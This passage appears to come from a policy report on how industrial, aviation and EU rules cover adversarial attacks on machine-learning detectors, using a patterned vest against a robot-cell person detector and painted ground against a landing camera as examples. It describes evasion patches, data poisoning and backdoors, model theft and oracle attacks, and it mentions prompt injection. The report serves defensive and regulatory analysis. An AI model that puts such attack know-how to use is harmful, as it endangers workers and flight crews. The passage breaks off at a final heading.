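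Each level corresponds to a list of technical requirements under seven headings, which the series calls foundational requirements: identification and authentication, use control (what each user may do), system integrity, data confidentiality, restricted data flow, timely response to events, and resource availability. The requirements tighten as the level rises, and logging in is a typical example. At level 1 the system must authenticate its human users, and at level 2 it must identify each of them individually. Level 3 adds a second proof of identity, such as a token, for access from untrusted networks, and level 4 extends this to all networks.

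A security level therefore measures how hard it is to get into a system and misuse it. Suppose a supplier offers the robot cell with either of two person detectors. A printed vest hides its wearer from one detector in 70% of images and from the other in 5%. Both detectors run on the same computer, with the same logins, signed updates and network filters, so they have the same capability level, which doesn't depend on how often the detector is right.

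The attacker descriptions in IEC 62443 could be adapted to grade adversarial robustness. A level 2 attacker might print an adversarial patch that someone else has published, a level 3 attacker might compute one on a similar detector, and a level 4 attacker might steal the model first. The skills in the descriptions would have to change, since designing a patch requires knowledge of machine learning rather than industrial control. Writing requirements that a detector could pass or fail at each level would be harder, and IEC 62443 has no such requirements.

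### The robot cell in zones

The table below shows one way to divide the robot cell. The target levels are estimates, and a real plant would derive them from its own risk assessment.

| Zone or conduit | Contents | Target level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety zone | Camera, vision computer, safety controller, stop circuit | 3 | An intruder could disable the stop |
| Control zone | Robot controller, operator panel | 2 | An intruder could make the arm move wrongly, but the safety zone would still stop it |
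| Plant network | Production servers, link to the offices | 1 | It has no direct control over the arm |
| Control conduit | Status and restart messages between the control and safety zones | 3 | A false message could restart the arm |
| Update conduit | New model files from the supplier | 3 | An altered file could make the detector miss people |

This arrangement handles many attacks well. If someone breaks into the plant network and sends the vision computer a doctored model, the computer checks the model's signature and rejects the model. If someone cuts the connection to the camera, the safety controller stops the arm.

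The safety zone should have a higher confidentiality level than its pictures of the factory floor alone would justify, because it also contains the model's weights. A thief who copies the weights can compute an adversarial pattern for that exact detector, and the patch that Cao and colleagues tested worked best on the detector for which they had optimised it. Keeping the weights confidential therefore gives some protection against adversarial patterns.

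The standards cover poisoning only in part. A signature shows who issued the model file and that nobody has changed it since. If an attacker tampered with the training data before the supplier signed the file, the signature is still valid even though the detector has a backdoor.

Someone with a grudge could replace the plant's high-visibility vests with similar ones that carry an adversarial pattern. When a worker wearing one walks into the cell, the network doesn't detect anyone, and the arm keeps moving. The attacker hasn't logged in to anything or sent a message. Only light from the vest has crossed the boundary of the safety zone, through the camera lens. That path isn't a conduit, because conduits connect zones and neither the vest nor the factory floor belongs to a zone. The camera's view therefore doesn't appear in the table, and no target level applies to it.

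Most of the seven headings make little sense if an engineer tries to repair the scheme by declaring the floor an untrusted zone and the light path a conduit. A vest has no way to authenticate itself, and the surest way to restrict the data flow would also block the camera's view. System integrity fits best, because it includes a requirement to validate the syntax and content of inputs that directly affect the control system. In practice this means rejecting values that are out of range, incomplete or malformed. An image of the vest has the right size and ordinary pixel values, so it passes. A generous reading of "content" might include adversarial patterns, but the requirement is the same at all four levels, so a higher target would not make the check stricter.

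Another system integrity requirement is that outputs go to a predetermined state when an attack prevents normal operation. For the arm, that state is standing still. But the requirement takes effect only if the system detects a problem, and the vision computer does not treat an empty floor as a problem.

The attack is less likely in a factory than on a road, because a plant can control who enters and what they wear, and can buy its vests from a known supplier. These precautions are sensible, but they fail against an insider and leave the detector just as easy to fool.

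### Guidance on combining safety and security

IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), usually known as IEC TR 63069, gives guidance on using IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together. About five of its roughly thirty pages deal with common terms whose definitions differ between documents.

The report treats safety and security as separate domains, each with its own people and results. It connects them through a security environment, which IEC defines as an area "where all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective". The safety functions are inside this area. The report's guiding principles are that security measures should protect safety functions, safety measures should not weaken security, and the two should not interfere with each other. Safety engineers may then assume that the security measures work when they evaluate a safety function.

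For example, the robot cell could carry its stop messages using an OPC Foundation specification that deals only with functional safety. The specification calls for a suitable security environment and a threat and risk analysis under IEC 62443 in the final application, and its compliance tests leave security out. Separating safety from security in this way is reasonable for messages, because cryptography can keep an attacker from forging them without any change to the safety function.

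Nothing outside the robot cell's detector can protect it from the vest in that way. The security team can implement every measure in IEC 62443 effectively, and the pattern can still hide the worker. If the safety team then assumes a working security environment, it treats an attack as dealt with although nobody has examined it. The phrase "all relevant" allows a better reading, in which a detector that resists adversarial inputs counts as one of the countermeasures. But the detector would then have to help provide the protection that its own safety analysis assumes, and the two teams could no longer work separately.

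The definition of an attack makes this reading less likely. IEC TR 63069 takes it from IEC 62443, where an attack is a deliberate attempt to evade security services and violate a system's security policy. The vest evades no security service, and it violates a policy only if the plant has one on clothing. A note to the definition is broader and describes an active attack as an attempt to alter a system's resources or affect their operation, which does fit the vest. The wording of ISO/SAE 21434, the car standard, covers a sticker without such interpretation.

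The report also recommends safety and security activities throughout the life cycle, and places the separate safety and security risk assessments within a higher-level risk assessment. The higher-level assessment would be a natural place to discuss the vest, because neither team has to take responsibility for the problem first. However, the section on malevolent actions lists foreseeable misuse under safety and the prevention of malevolent actions under security, so the vest would probably end up with the security team.

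A trade-off analysis deals with measures that improve safety but weaken security, or the reverse. For example, the security team might want to add a runtime detector that stops the arm whenever an image looks suspicious. The robot cell can simply stop to stay safe, unlike a car that loses its camera images, so a false alarm interrupts production but injures nobody directly. The indirect effects could still be serious, because workers who face a stoppage every hour may bypass the camera. IEC 61508 already advises engineers to consider whether activating a safety function spuriously creates a new hazard.

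*Integrated Functional Safety and Cybersecurity. Analysis Method for Smart Manufacturing Systems* (Kosmowski, Śliwiński and Piesik, 2019) goes further than coordinating two analyses and addresses safety and security in a single method based on IEC 61508 and IEC 62443. Such a method still takes its account of attacks from IEC 62443, so combining the two analyses would not by itself cover the vest.

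IEC TS 63074, *Safety of machinery* (2023), is a more specific guide for machinery, covering the parts of IEC 62443 that matter for safety-related control systems. CENELEC, the European body for electrical standards, adopted it unchanged in 2024. It focuses on intentional malicious actions and describes how each of the seven foundational requirements could affect the safety-related control system. Its chapter on protection against corruption, a phrase also used in the EU Machinery Regulation, covers countermeasures for authentication, network architecture, portable devices, wireless links, remote access and direct physical connections.

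All of these are ways into the control system. IEC excludes deliberate changes to the hardware, such as rewiring, and physical manipulation that bypasses the safety system. Taping over the robot cell's camera would probably count as such manipulation and fall outside the document's scope. The vest is harder to classify because its wearer doesn't touch the control system. The scope doesn't exclude it, but none of the listed countermeasures would stop it.

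### Reports and guidance on AI

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is a cross-industry technical report, so it contains advice but no requirements. Its section on malicious inputs covers general mitigations and attacks on the model, including poisoning.

The chapter on verification has the more practical advice. Developers should check that every dangerous situation in the hazard analysis has matching test data, that the data cover the reasonable variations of each situation, and that there are enough data. They should also check that the results stay stable under the variations "expected for inputs" that a person would group together. In the robot cell, for example, the model should still classify a worker as a worker when the vest is different.

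ISO/IEC suggest achieving this stability with smaller models where they are good enough, since large ones can be too sensitive. Developers can also generate adversarial inputs for testing, train on them, or try to detect them. They can also measure a "safe radius", roughly how much an input can change before the output does. The report calls this an emerging discipline. To guard against poisoning, developers should review where the training and test data came from and how they were collected, to make sure nobody has maliciously altered them.

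This is the most useful material on the subject in any of the industrial documents, but the word "expected" limits it, because ordinary vests may look nothing like one an attacker would design. The suggestion to generate adversarial inputs goes further, but the report gives no threat model for the search and no pass criterion, so a developer could follow the advice by trying one weak attack for an afternoon.

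The report also notes that it is difficult to give credit for any defence that works through training. In conventional safety software, engineers usually design protective measures so that they don't interfere with each other, and can test each one separately. But training data added to reduce one risk may change how the network behaves in other situations. If the supplier retrains the robot cell's detector on adversarial vests, it has to retest whether the detector recognises a worker kneeling behind a pallet.

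One remedy in the report is to change the design so that safety no longer depends on the model. The plant could restore the light curtain as the SIL 2 safety function and use the camera only to slow the arm when someone approaches. A vest that fools the camera would then cause a short delay, and the curtain would still stop the arm. But the plant would lose the camera's main benefit, because the curtain also stops the arm for every pallet.

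The new IEC 61508 relies on the ISO/IEC TS 22440 project for Class II software. Part 1, *Artificial intelligence*, will contain the requirements, and the committee registered it as a project in May 2024. ISO/IEC closed comments on a committee draft of Part 3, which contains the examples, in April 2026. Part 1's treatment of attacks will matter because IEC 61508 itself has no security requirements after the hazard analysis. For a Class II detector, TS 22440 is therefore the only place in the safety framework where a requirement on adversarial robustness could appear.

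Government agencies have been more cautious. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and eight partner agencies, including those of Australia, Germany and the UK. It is written for operators of critical infrastructure and covers AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical processes. Its strongest statement is that AI such as large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these environments.

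It isn't clear how far this applies to a person detector. The reasons given for it are unreliability and a tendency to make up information, which mainly concern language models. In the same document, CISA and its partners list "maintaining a known safe state" among the possible tasks for small predictive models on local controllers, which suggests that they don't reject every use of machine learning in or near a safety function.

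The guidance warns that someone could manipulate AI data, models or software to bypass functional safety measures. Its AI-specific example is prompt injection, where instructions hidden in text take over a language model. The robot cell's detector takes no text input, so the operator would have to work out the equivalent attack for a camera. The guidance also tells operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, provide a fallback to conventional automation or manual operation, and train staff to check AI outputs against other sensors.

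A human in the loop can't help with the stop itself, because the arm may reach the worker before anyone looks at a screen. Conventional automation and a second sensor suit the robot cell better. A laser scanner at floor level measures the distance to a worker's legs, so the pattern on the vest doesn't affect it.

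## What the aviation rules and guidance require

Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft, an aviation authority has to certify the design. In Europe that authority is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), and in the United States it is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). EASA's rules are free to read, but the industry standards that fill in the detail cost money, as do those for cars and factories.

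EASA's guidance on machine learning includes a use case on visual landing guidance, which the agency studied with the company Daedalean. Suppose such a system has a camera in the aircraft's nose and a neural network that finds the outline of the runway in each image. A computer uses the outline to work out whether the aircraft is too high, too low or off to one side, and shows the pilots a correction. Now suppose an attacker paints a pattern on the ground just short of the runway, causing the network to misplace the runway by several metres. Only experiments on aircraft vision systems can show whether this attack could work, but a manufacturer is more likely to run them if a rule requires it to consider the attack.

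### Security as part of airworthiness

In 2020 EASA added cybersecurity to its certification specifications for large aeroplanes and helicopters. The clause for large aeroplanes, CS 25.1319, requires the manufacturer to protect the aircraft's systems against "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction" that could make the aircraft unsafe. The manufacturer must identify the security risks, reduce them to an acceptable level, and verify that the protection works. EASA expects verification to combine analysis, reviews and security-oriented robustness testing.

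An accompanying document, AMC 20-42, describes how to comply. An AMC, or "acceptable means of compliance", is a method that EASA has agreed in advance to accept, although a manufacturer may propose another. *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024), a paper from the US manufacturers' trade body, the Aerospace Industries Association, names the two industry standards that AMC 20-42 recognises, ED-202A for the process and ED-203A for the methods. EUROCAE publishes them in Europe under these names, and RTCA publishes them in the US as DO-326A and DO-356A.

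Aviation grades the rigour of software development with DALs. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and level D for software whose failure would have minor effects. The security standards add a parallel scale, the security assurance level (SAL), whose level 3 applies to the more severe threats. The Aerospace Industries Association describes SALs as a way of assuring that developers have minimized vulnerabilities, from architecture to verification. SALs therefore resemble the car industry's ASILs more than the security levels of IEC 62443. Like both of those scales, SALs don't specify how often a network must be right when someone is trying to mislead it.

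Before the rules took effect, manufacturers pointed out that it is difficult to convert a security risk into the units of a safety analysis. EASA's *Comment-Response Document 2019-01* (2020) collects 287 comments on the draft rules. In one, Rolls-Royce asked what units and threshold to use for an acceptable security risk. Engine makers usually count hazardous events per flying hour, and the company asked whether they should express cyber risks in the same unit and keep the threshold of 10⁻⁹. EASA referred Rolls-Royce to a table in ED-203A.

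The landing camera shows why the conversion is awkward. At a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet that flies ten million hours a year would have one such event in about a hundred years. But if the painted pattern misleads the camera on one approach in a thousand, and fifty aircraft a day land on that runway, one crew would receive wrong guidance about every twenty days. Flight records from before the attack would not reveal this rate, which depends on whether someone paints the pattern and how busy the runway is.

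Another commenter, John Connolly of the engineering company Atkins, proposed adding unauthorised electronic interactions to CS 25.1309, which contains the general safety requirements for aircraft equipment and systems. This would make it consistent with the security rule, CS 25.1319. EASA replied that it might propose a reference from one clause to the other in a future amendment. Connolly also objected that the draft treated intentional electronic interaction as the only source of threat. EASA answered that the definition was in ED-202A.

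### Whether paint is an electronic interaction

EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to the Articles* (2023) describes an intentional unauthorised electronic interaction as deliberately engaging in "electronic activities or communications" without permission, such as accessing or modifying computer systems, networks or data. The person must also intend to disclose sensitive information, modify data, disrupt normal operations or keep legitimate users out.

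Painting the pattern meets most of this description. The attacker acts deliberately, has no permission, and wants to disrupt a landing. But painting the ground is not an electronic activity, and the attacker does not gain access to any computer, network or data.

The narrower reading seems more natural, though a manufacturer's security team could argue for a wider one. They could say that the attacker has caused a false electronic input, because the camera turns the pattern into electronic data and the network acts on that data. But then nearly everything a sensor can detect would count as an electronic interaction, and the word "electronic" would exclude very little.

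Under the narrower reading, EASA's description covers only one of two attacks that have the same purpose and possible harm. Many airports guide landing aircraft with radio beams. Transmitting a false beam is an electronic communication, so that attack fits the description. If a manufacturer replaces the radio receiver with a camera, an attacker can use paint to create a false impression of the runway, and that attack does not fit.

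EASA wrote this description for its rules on organisations. For the aircraft itself, the definition in ED-202A applies, and broadening its wording could bring the paint within CS 25.1319. The car standard ISO/SAE 21434 does not have this problem because its definition of an attack path covers any deliberate action.

### EASA's objectives for machine learning

EASA's Concept Paper on machine learning, whose second issue dates from March 2024, applies to AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them. It gives manufacturers guidance on what EASA is likely to expect. EASA states that the guidance is not yet definitive, but the agency can refer to it in an individual certification project.

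Three of its objectives concern information security. Under IS-01, the applicant should identify, for each AI-based system and its data sets, the security risks that affect safety, including the threats that machine learning introduces. EASA suggests considering three kinds of attack, which the table applies to the landing camera.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Example for the landing camera | Verification that EASA mentions |
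|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Looks for small changes to the input that greatly change the output | Paints a pattern near the runway | Adversarial cases, under objective LM-13 |
| Poisoning | Alters data to change the model's behaviour in a chosen direction | Adds images with wrongly drawn runway outlines to the training data | Screening the model before it enters service |
| Oracle | Feeds in chosen inputs and studies the outputs | Tests a landing computer taken from a scrapped aircraft | None specific to this attack |

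A competitor could use an oracle attack to copy the model. EASA warns against treating this only as a loss of intellectual property, because the model's outputs also help an attacker design a more harmful attack. Someone with the landing computer on a bench could show it thousands of images, learn which patterns move the runway outline furthest, and then paint those patterns at a runway.

EASA's description of evasion doesn't depend on how the attacker changes the input, so a manufacturer following IS-01 should consider the painted pattern even if CS 25.1319 doesn't cover it. However, EASA bases the same part of the Concept Paper on the 2020 rules about electronic interaction and applies AMC 20-42 to machine learning with adaptations. A manufacturer could therefore argue that paint is a matter of physical security and outside the objective. That argument looks weak because EASA names evasion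 explicitly, but only a binding rule would settle the question.

Under IS-02, the applicant should document how it will reduce the risks. EASA refers to a 2021 list of protective measures from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and notes that some of them match the objectives for learning assurance. Learning assurance is EASA's term for the planned work that shows developers have found and corrected errors in the data and training.

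The overlap saves effort, but a check for accidental errors can miss deliberate ones. For example, developers might verify that their images cover every type of runway in all the weather in which the system may operate. That check would reveal a shortage of snowy runways, but not a hundred poisoned images among a hundred thousand if the attacker had made them look typical.

Under IS-03, the applicant should validate and verify that the protective measures reduce the risk to an acceptable level. EASA expects the applicant to do this during the ordinary verification steps of development, with the specific threat in mind. For poisoning, EASA cites STRIP, a method of screening for backdoors, as an example. For evasion, it refers to the guidance under LM-13, the learning assurance objective on verification for adversarial cases.

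The reference to LM-13 allows a single set of robustness tests to support both the safety evidence and the security evidence. The publicly available texts for cars and factories don't link a security objective to the verification of a model this directly. But IS-03, like the testing advice in ISO/IEC TR 5469, gives no threat model or pass criterion.

### Designing for defences that may fail

EASA writes that the security of machine learning is still under study and that there are "no commonly recognised protection measures" that have proved effective in all cases. It concludes that the protection of an AI system may degrade faster than that of ordinary aviation technology. Systems should therefore be able to fail safely and securely when someone attacks them in an unforeseen way.

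For an aircraft about to land, failing safely could mean withdrawing the guidance so that the pilots climb away and try again. A misled network may output a wrong outline with high confidence, so the design would need an independent source, such as a satellite navigation position, and a rule that withdraws the guidance when the two disagree.

The Concept Paper has a separate chapter on reducing the safety risks of AI, but the wording of IS-01 to IS-03 does not exempt a manufacturer from the security work if it adds an independent check. The manufacturer would still have to identify the attack, document the check as its response, and verify that the check works against that attack. The verification matters because someone could paint the pattern and also transmit false satellite signals, which would shift both positions in the same direction.

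Pilots are another safeguard, and in clear weather they can see when the runway is not where the display places it. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, cautions that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough and that people may trust a system too much. A pilot who has followed correct guidance on many approaches may take a moment to doubt it when it is wrong.

EASA also expects manufacturers to compare in-service data with the original safety assessment to detect when safety margins shrink. This should reveal, for example, that a worn lens is making the network less accurate. The comparison gives little warning of an attack, because an attack method doesn't show up in the data until someone has used it against an aircraft.

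### Duties on organisations

Part-IS, a set of EU rules on how aviation organisations manage information security, complements the aircraft rules. According to EASA, it took effect on 16 October 2025 for design and production organisations and airports, and on 22 February 2026 for airlines, maintenance companies and training organisations.

Each organisation must run an information security management system. EASA's *AMC & GM to Part-IS.D.OR* (2025) lists its main tasks, including identifying everything exposed to security risks, treating the risks, detecting security events, and reporting them externally. The organisation must also identify the interfaces with other organisations that could expose it to risk. An organisation that believes it poses no security risk to aviation safety can apply for an exemption, but it must support the application with a documented risk assessment.

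These duties apply well to data poisoning. The company that designs the landing system may buy its runway images from a supplier, and the supplier's storage is then an interface through which someone could alter the data. EASA calls the wider set of connected organisations a functional chain. The danger usually appears in the aircraft but starts with an organisation further up the chain, so each organisation should pass what it knows about a risk to the next one.

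In its 2025 guidance, EASA also describes an exchange between the safety assessment and the security assessment. The safety team describes the system and its hazards, and gives the security team a target for how likely a successful compromise may be. The target is stricter for worse consequences. The security team reports the likelihood its measures achieve, along with any further threats and hazards it finds. The teams repeat the exchange until the safety risk is acceptable.

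This goes further than the communication channel the car standards require, because the safety team's target determines when the security team can stop. The description is guidance, though, so an organisation may comply in another way.

The painted pattern is harder to fit into the exchange because the security team would have to estimate the likelihood of a successful compromise of information, and paint on the ground compromises no information in the usual sense. Even if the team counted the attack as a compromise, it would have few past cases from which to estimate a likelihood. EASA tells the teams to account for the uncertainty in these figures, but for attacks on a neural network, that uncertainty could easily be larger than the difference between an acceptable and an unacceptable risk.

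### The manufacturers' complaint

Two committees, SAE's G-34 in the United States and EUROCAE's WG-114 in Europe, are jointly responsible for detailed methods for certifying machine learning. Their joint standard is ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. In February 2024 the Aerospace Industries Association complained that the standards work covered unintentional errors but not deliberate attacks. It called on the committees to start work on security immediately so that the first edition would include it.

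The complaint came from the companies that would have to follow the standard. Its working group consisted of people from GE Aerospace, Honeywell and Northrop Grumman. They had a commercial reason for wanting more requirements. If no standard explains how to show that a model is secure, a manufacturer may be unable to produce the evidence the authority needs to grant a certificate.

The Aerospace Industries Association accepted that the existing security standards might help protect the onboard software that runs a model, but judged them insufficient for the aircraft as a whole because the training data and the model's development environment are also sources of risk. Software on the ground, such as that for air traffic management, had a standard for safe development but none for the security of individual applications.

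Besides data poisoning, the paper describes three threats that are specific to machine learning:

- Bias introduction adds an unwanted bias to the model's output.
- A model logic threat extracts the model so that the attacker can study it.
- Model bypassing creates conditions in which the system never calls on the model at all.

The painted pattern does not clearly fit any of these threats, since it leaves the model running and gives it a misleading image. The association came closest when it discussed flaws in code that processes external inputs, and it expected existing processes to deal with most of those flaws. But the image of the painted ground, like the image of the vest in the robot cell, would pass any check for malformed input. The committees could therefore have covered every threat on the list and still missed evasion.

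EASA's Concept Paper appeared the following month and named evasion and poisoning, so the regulator, at least, had considered deliberate attacks. But EASA planned to complete its suggested methods partly from ED-324, the committees' standard, so a gap there could carry over into how EASA applies its own objectives. Whether ED-324 resolves the complaint depends on what it requires for protecting training data and testing against adversarial inputs. EASA's September 2026 overview of its AI work doesn't mention the standard, so it isn't evidence either way.

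### European rules in preparation

EASA has begun turning its guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA describes them as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements include cybersecurity, so the aviation specifications should have to address it as well.

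Public accounts of the proposal give little prominence to security. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) names AI assurance, human factors and ethics as areas of focus. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA lists the technical problems that the proposal addresses, such as unintended behaviour, uncertain outputs and data from outside the intended operating conditions, but does not list attackers. These accounts are short and may leave out relevant details. EASA also mentions a requirement for "technical robustness", which could mean robustness to attack or, equally, to conditions such as fog and glare.

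Two of the proposed limits, whatever their purpose, would reduce the danger from attacks. EASA told Halldale that it would not permit certified systems to keep learning in operation, and that model updates would go through a controlled and documented process. An attacker could then not corrupt a model gradually by feeding misleading images to aircraft in service. EASA also intends at first to limit how critical a function AI may perform, which would reduce the harm from a successful attack.

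The consultation ran for three months, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect the general specifications to the existing aviation rules. The paper that EASA presented in September 2026 lists neither the second proposal nor a final version of the first among recent work. The delay is not surprising, since Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows this phase of the work running until 2027.

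The second proposal is well suited to settling whether aircraft security rules cover a painted pattern. In its terms of reference for the project, EASA lists Part-IS among the related regulations and plans to amend all related certification specifications and means of compliance. It could therefore extend AMC 20-42 to cover adversarial inputs that reach a model through a sensor. A sentence stating that evasion is covered however the attacker alters the input would remove the doubt.

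EASA released a proposed third issue of the Concept Paper on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it adds more AI techniques and extends the guidance to advanced automation, in which the human may supervise remotely or be absent. With nobody on board to look outside, a camera-based landing system would lose one of its main safeguards against misleading images, and safety would depend more on meeting the security objectives.

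### The American position

The FAA worked with EASA on common cybersecurity rules but wanted more room to vary them. In comments on EASA's 2019 draft, the FAA warned that one set of guidance for every kind of product could be too lax for some and too strict for others. It objected in particular that the draft would impose airliner-level requirements on helicopter makers at prohibitive cost. EASA noted both comments.

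When the Aerospace Industries Association wrote its paper in February 2024, the FAA had no general rule equivalent to CS 25.1319 and imposed matching requirements through special conditions, which apply to one certification project at a time. The association expected a formal rule that year, but the FAA had published only a proposal, in August, by the end of the year. The proposed requirements also concern intentional unauthorised electronic interactions, so the same doubt about paint applies to them.

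The Aerospace Industries Association reported that the FAA's draft roadmap for machine learning didn't specifically address cybersecurity. The FAA wanted to start with low-risk applications and expected designers to plan for the AI to fail. Planning for failure can limit the damage from attacks as well as accidents, provided designers don't assume that the camera will fail on only one approach. An attacker who puts paint on the ground could make the camera fail on every approach to the same runway until someone removes the paint.

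## European law and standards for the security of AI

The rules for cars, factories and aircraft mostly describe attackers who break into a system, so they are hard to apply to someone who fools a model with a printed vest or a painted runway. Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) to address inputs designed to make a model fail, whether digital or physical. However, Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, aircraft or machines.

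### What Article 15 requires

The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the full text, which covers faults and attacks in separate paragraphs. Under paragraph 4, systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which providers may achieve through redundancy, such as a backup or fail-safe plan. Under paragraph 5, systems must be resilient against unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter their use, outputs or performance. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes a similar distinction in machine learning research between adversarial robustness and non-adversarial robustness, which often concerns shifts in the data.

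Paragraph 5 lists the AI-specific problems: data poisoning, poisoning of pretrained components, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Providers must, "where appropriate", take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control them. The Commission's non-binding summary on the same page omits this important qualification.

On a lenient reading, a provider may ignore adversarial inputs if it thinks an attack is implausible. On a strict reading, the exemption covers only systems to which an attack cannot apply, such as a rule-based system with no training data to poison. The preceding sentence of the article points to a reading between these two, because it requires solutions that suit the circumstances and the risks. A provider would then need a risk assessment to justify leaving out a measure, and that justification would be hard to write for a detector that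 keeps a robot arm from hitting people.

Article 15 requires systems to reach an "appropriate" level of robustness but sets no minimum, and it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. Providers must declare a system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and Article 13 also requires them to state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity for which they tested it. A buyer might therefore learn that an adversarial vest hides its wearer from a detector in 70% of images, but that figure would not by itself make the detector illegal.

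### How far it reaches

AI in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component and EU product law requires a third-party assessment of the product. Annex I of the AI Act divides the product laws into two sections. Article 15 applies directly to products under the laws in Section A, which include medical devices and lifts. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to products under the laws in Section B, which have included cars and aircraft from the start. Machinery was in Section A until July 2026, when Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved it to Section B.

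| AI system | How Article 15 reaches it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Safety components in running road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity | Directly, as a use listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components in medical devices and lifts | Directly | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety components in machinery | The Commission must add requirements that reflect it to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
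| Safety components in aircraft | The Commission must take it into account when making aviation rules | No deadline |
| Safety components in cars | The Commission must take it into account when making type-approval rules | No deadline |

The duty for machinery is stronger than the one for cars and aircraft. The Commission could take Article 15 into account and still decide that a car's approval under UN Regulation No. 155 provides enough protection. However, according to a recital in the 2026 amendment, the laws in Section B are expected to incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course". EASA's proposed specifications are a step towards this for aviation.

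The Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027, but they have been postponed. The European Commission's proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), would have linked the start to the availability of standards and other support. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, citing delays in the standards and in setting up national authorities. As of December 2026, no provider has to comply with Article 15 yet.

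A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. This is a common way to introduce product rules, but it works poorly against evasion attacks because attack methods keep improving.

### The Machinery Regulation

Machinery has its own rules, which start sooner. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions describes the correction that made this date six days later than the one first printed. Two of the safety requirements in Annex III of the consolidated text, EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), concern attackers.

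Section 1.1.9, on protection against corruption, requires that connecting another device to the machine not create a hazard. The manufacturer must identify the software and data that are critical for safety and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in that software.

In the robot cell, where a camera stops the arm when someone walks in, this covers the file containing the detector's weights. It probably does not cover the supplier's training images, because they are not part of the machine. The vest corrupts neither software nor data, so it seems to fall outside section 1.1.9 too.

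Section 1.2.1, on control systems, is more useful against the vest. It requires control systems to withstand, where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that lead to a hazardous situation. The attacker does not have to connect to the machine. The manufacturer could still argue, as under IEC 61508, that a patterned vest in a factory is not foreseeable. An employee who swaps the vests might also fall outside the section, since an employee of the plant may not be a "third party".

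European standards bodies drafted prEN 50742, *Safety of machinery — Protection against corruption*, to help manufacturers meet the first of these requirements. A standard on corruption can specify how to protect the detector's files and record changes to them. A test of whether the detector recognises a worker in an unusual vest fits less naturally in such a standard.

### When a detector counts as self-evolving

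Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". It also lists machines that contain such systems, but the listing covers only those systems. In both cases, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products.

It is unclear whether this includes a detector whose weights no longer change. "Self-evolving" more naturally describes a system that keeps learning after the sale. That reading could exclude most of the detectors in use, because suppliers have good reason to freeze a safety detector's weights when any change means testing it again. One can also argue for a broader reading that includes these detectors, because their behaviour evolved during training and an outside check is needed precisely because the result is opaque.

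If the robot cell's detector isn't self-evolving and nothing else in the cell requires outside assessment, the manufacturer can assess the cell without a third party. The detector is then also not a high-risk system under the AI Act, so the AI requirements that the Commission must add by August 2028 would not apply to it. Freezing the weights makes a detector more predictable, but an attacker can still search for a pattern that fools it.

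The rules differ if the supplier sells the camera and detector separately as a protective device. Devices that detect people are in another part of the same annex, and their manufacturers can avoid using a notified body only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, and products that follow them are presumed to meet the law. None yet covers AI under the Machinery Regulation, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). For now, the same network could need an outside assessment when sold as a separate device but not when built into a robot cell.

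Until such standards exist, manufacturers of high-risk machinery may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, describes the move to Section B as a reorganisation of duties and warns that its effect depends on what the Commission puts in the new requirements.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers products with digital elements that connect to a device or network. It excludes cars under type approval and certified aircraft products, which have their own cybersecurity rules, but includes most modern machinery. Manufacturers must design products securely, supply security updates and handle vulnerabilities. Most of these duties start on 11 December 2027. However, since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting,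 with a first warning due within 24 hours.

The Act defines a vulnerability broadly enough that a detector's weakness to a printed pattern could qualify. If someone used a vest with such a pattern in a factory, the detector's manufacturer might have to report the weakness. The manufacturer would first need reliable evidence of an attack, which the detector's output alone does not provide.

Compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act can also satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 for a high-risk system. According to a recital in the EUR-Lex text of the 2026 amendment, this applies only to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers the Article 15 requirements, so a declaration about passwords and updates alone would not be enough.

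The shortcut may not carry over to machinery. The Commission has to carry over the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 and four other articles, but the shortcut is not in any of them. The Commission could add an equivalent, which would make sense because the maker of the robot cell might otherwise have to prove the same thing twice.

### What the draft standard adds

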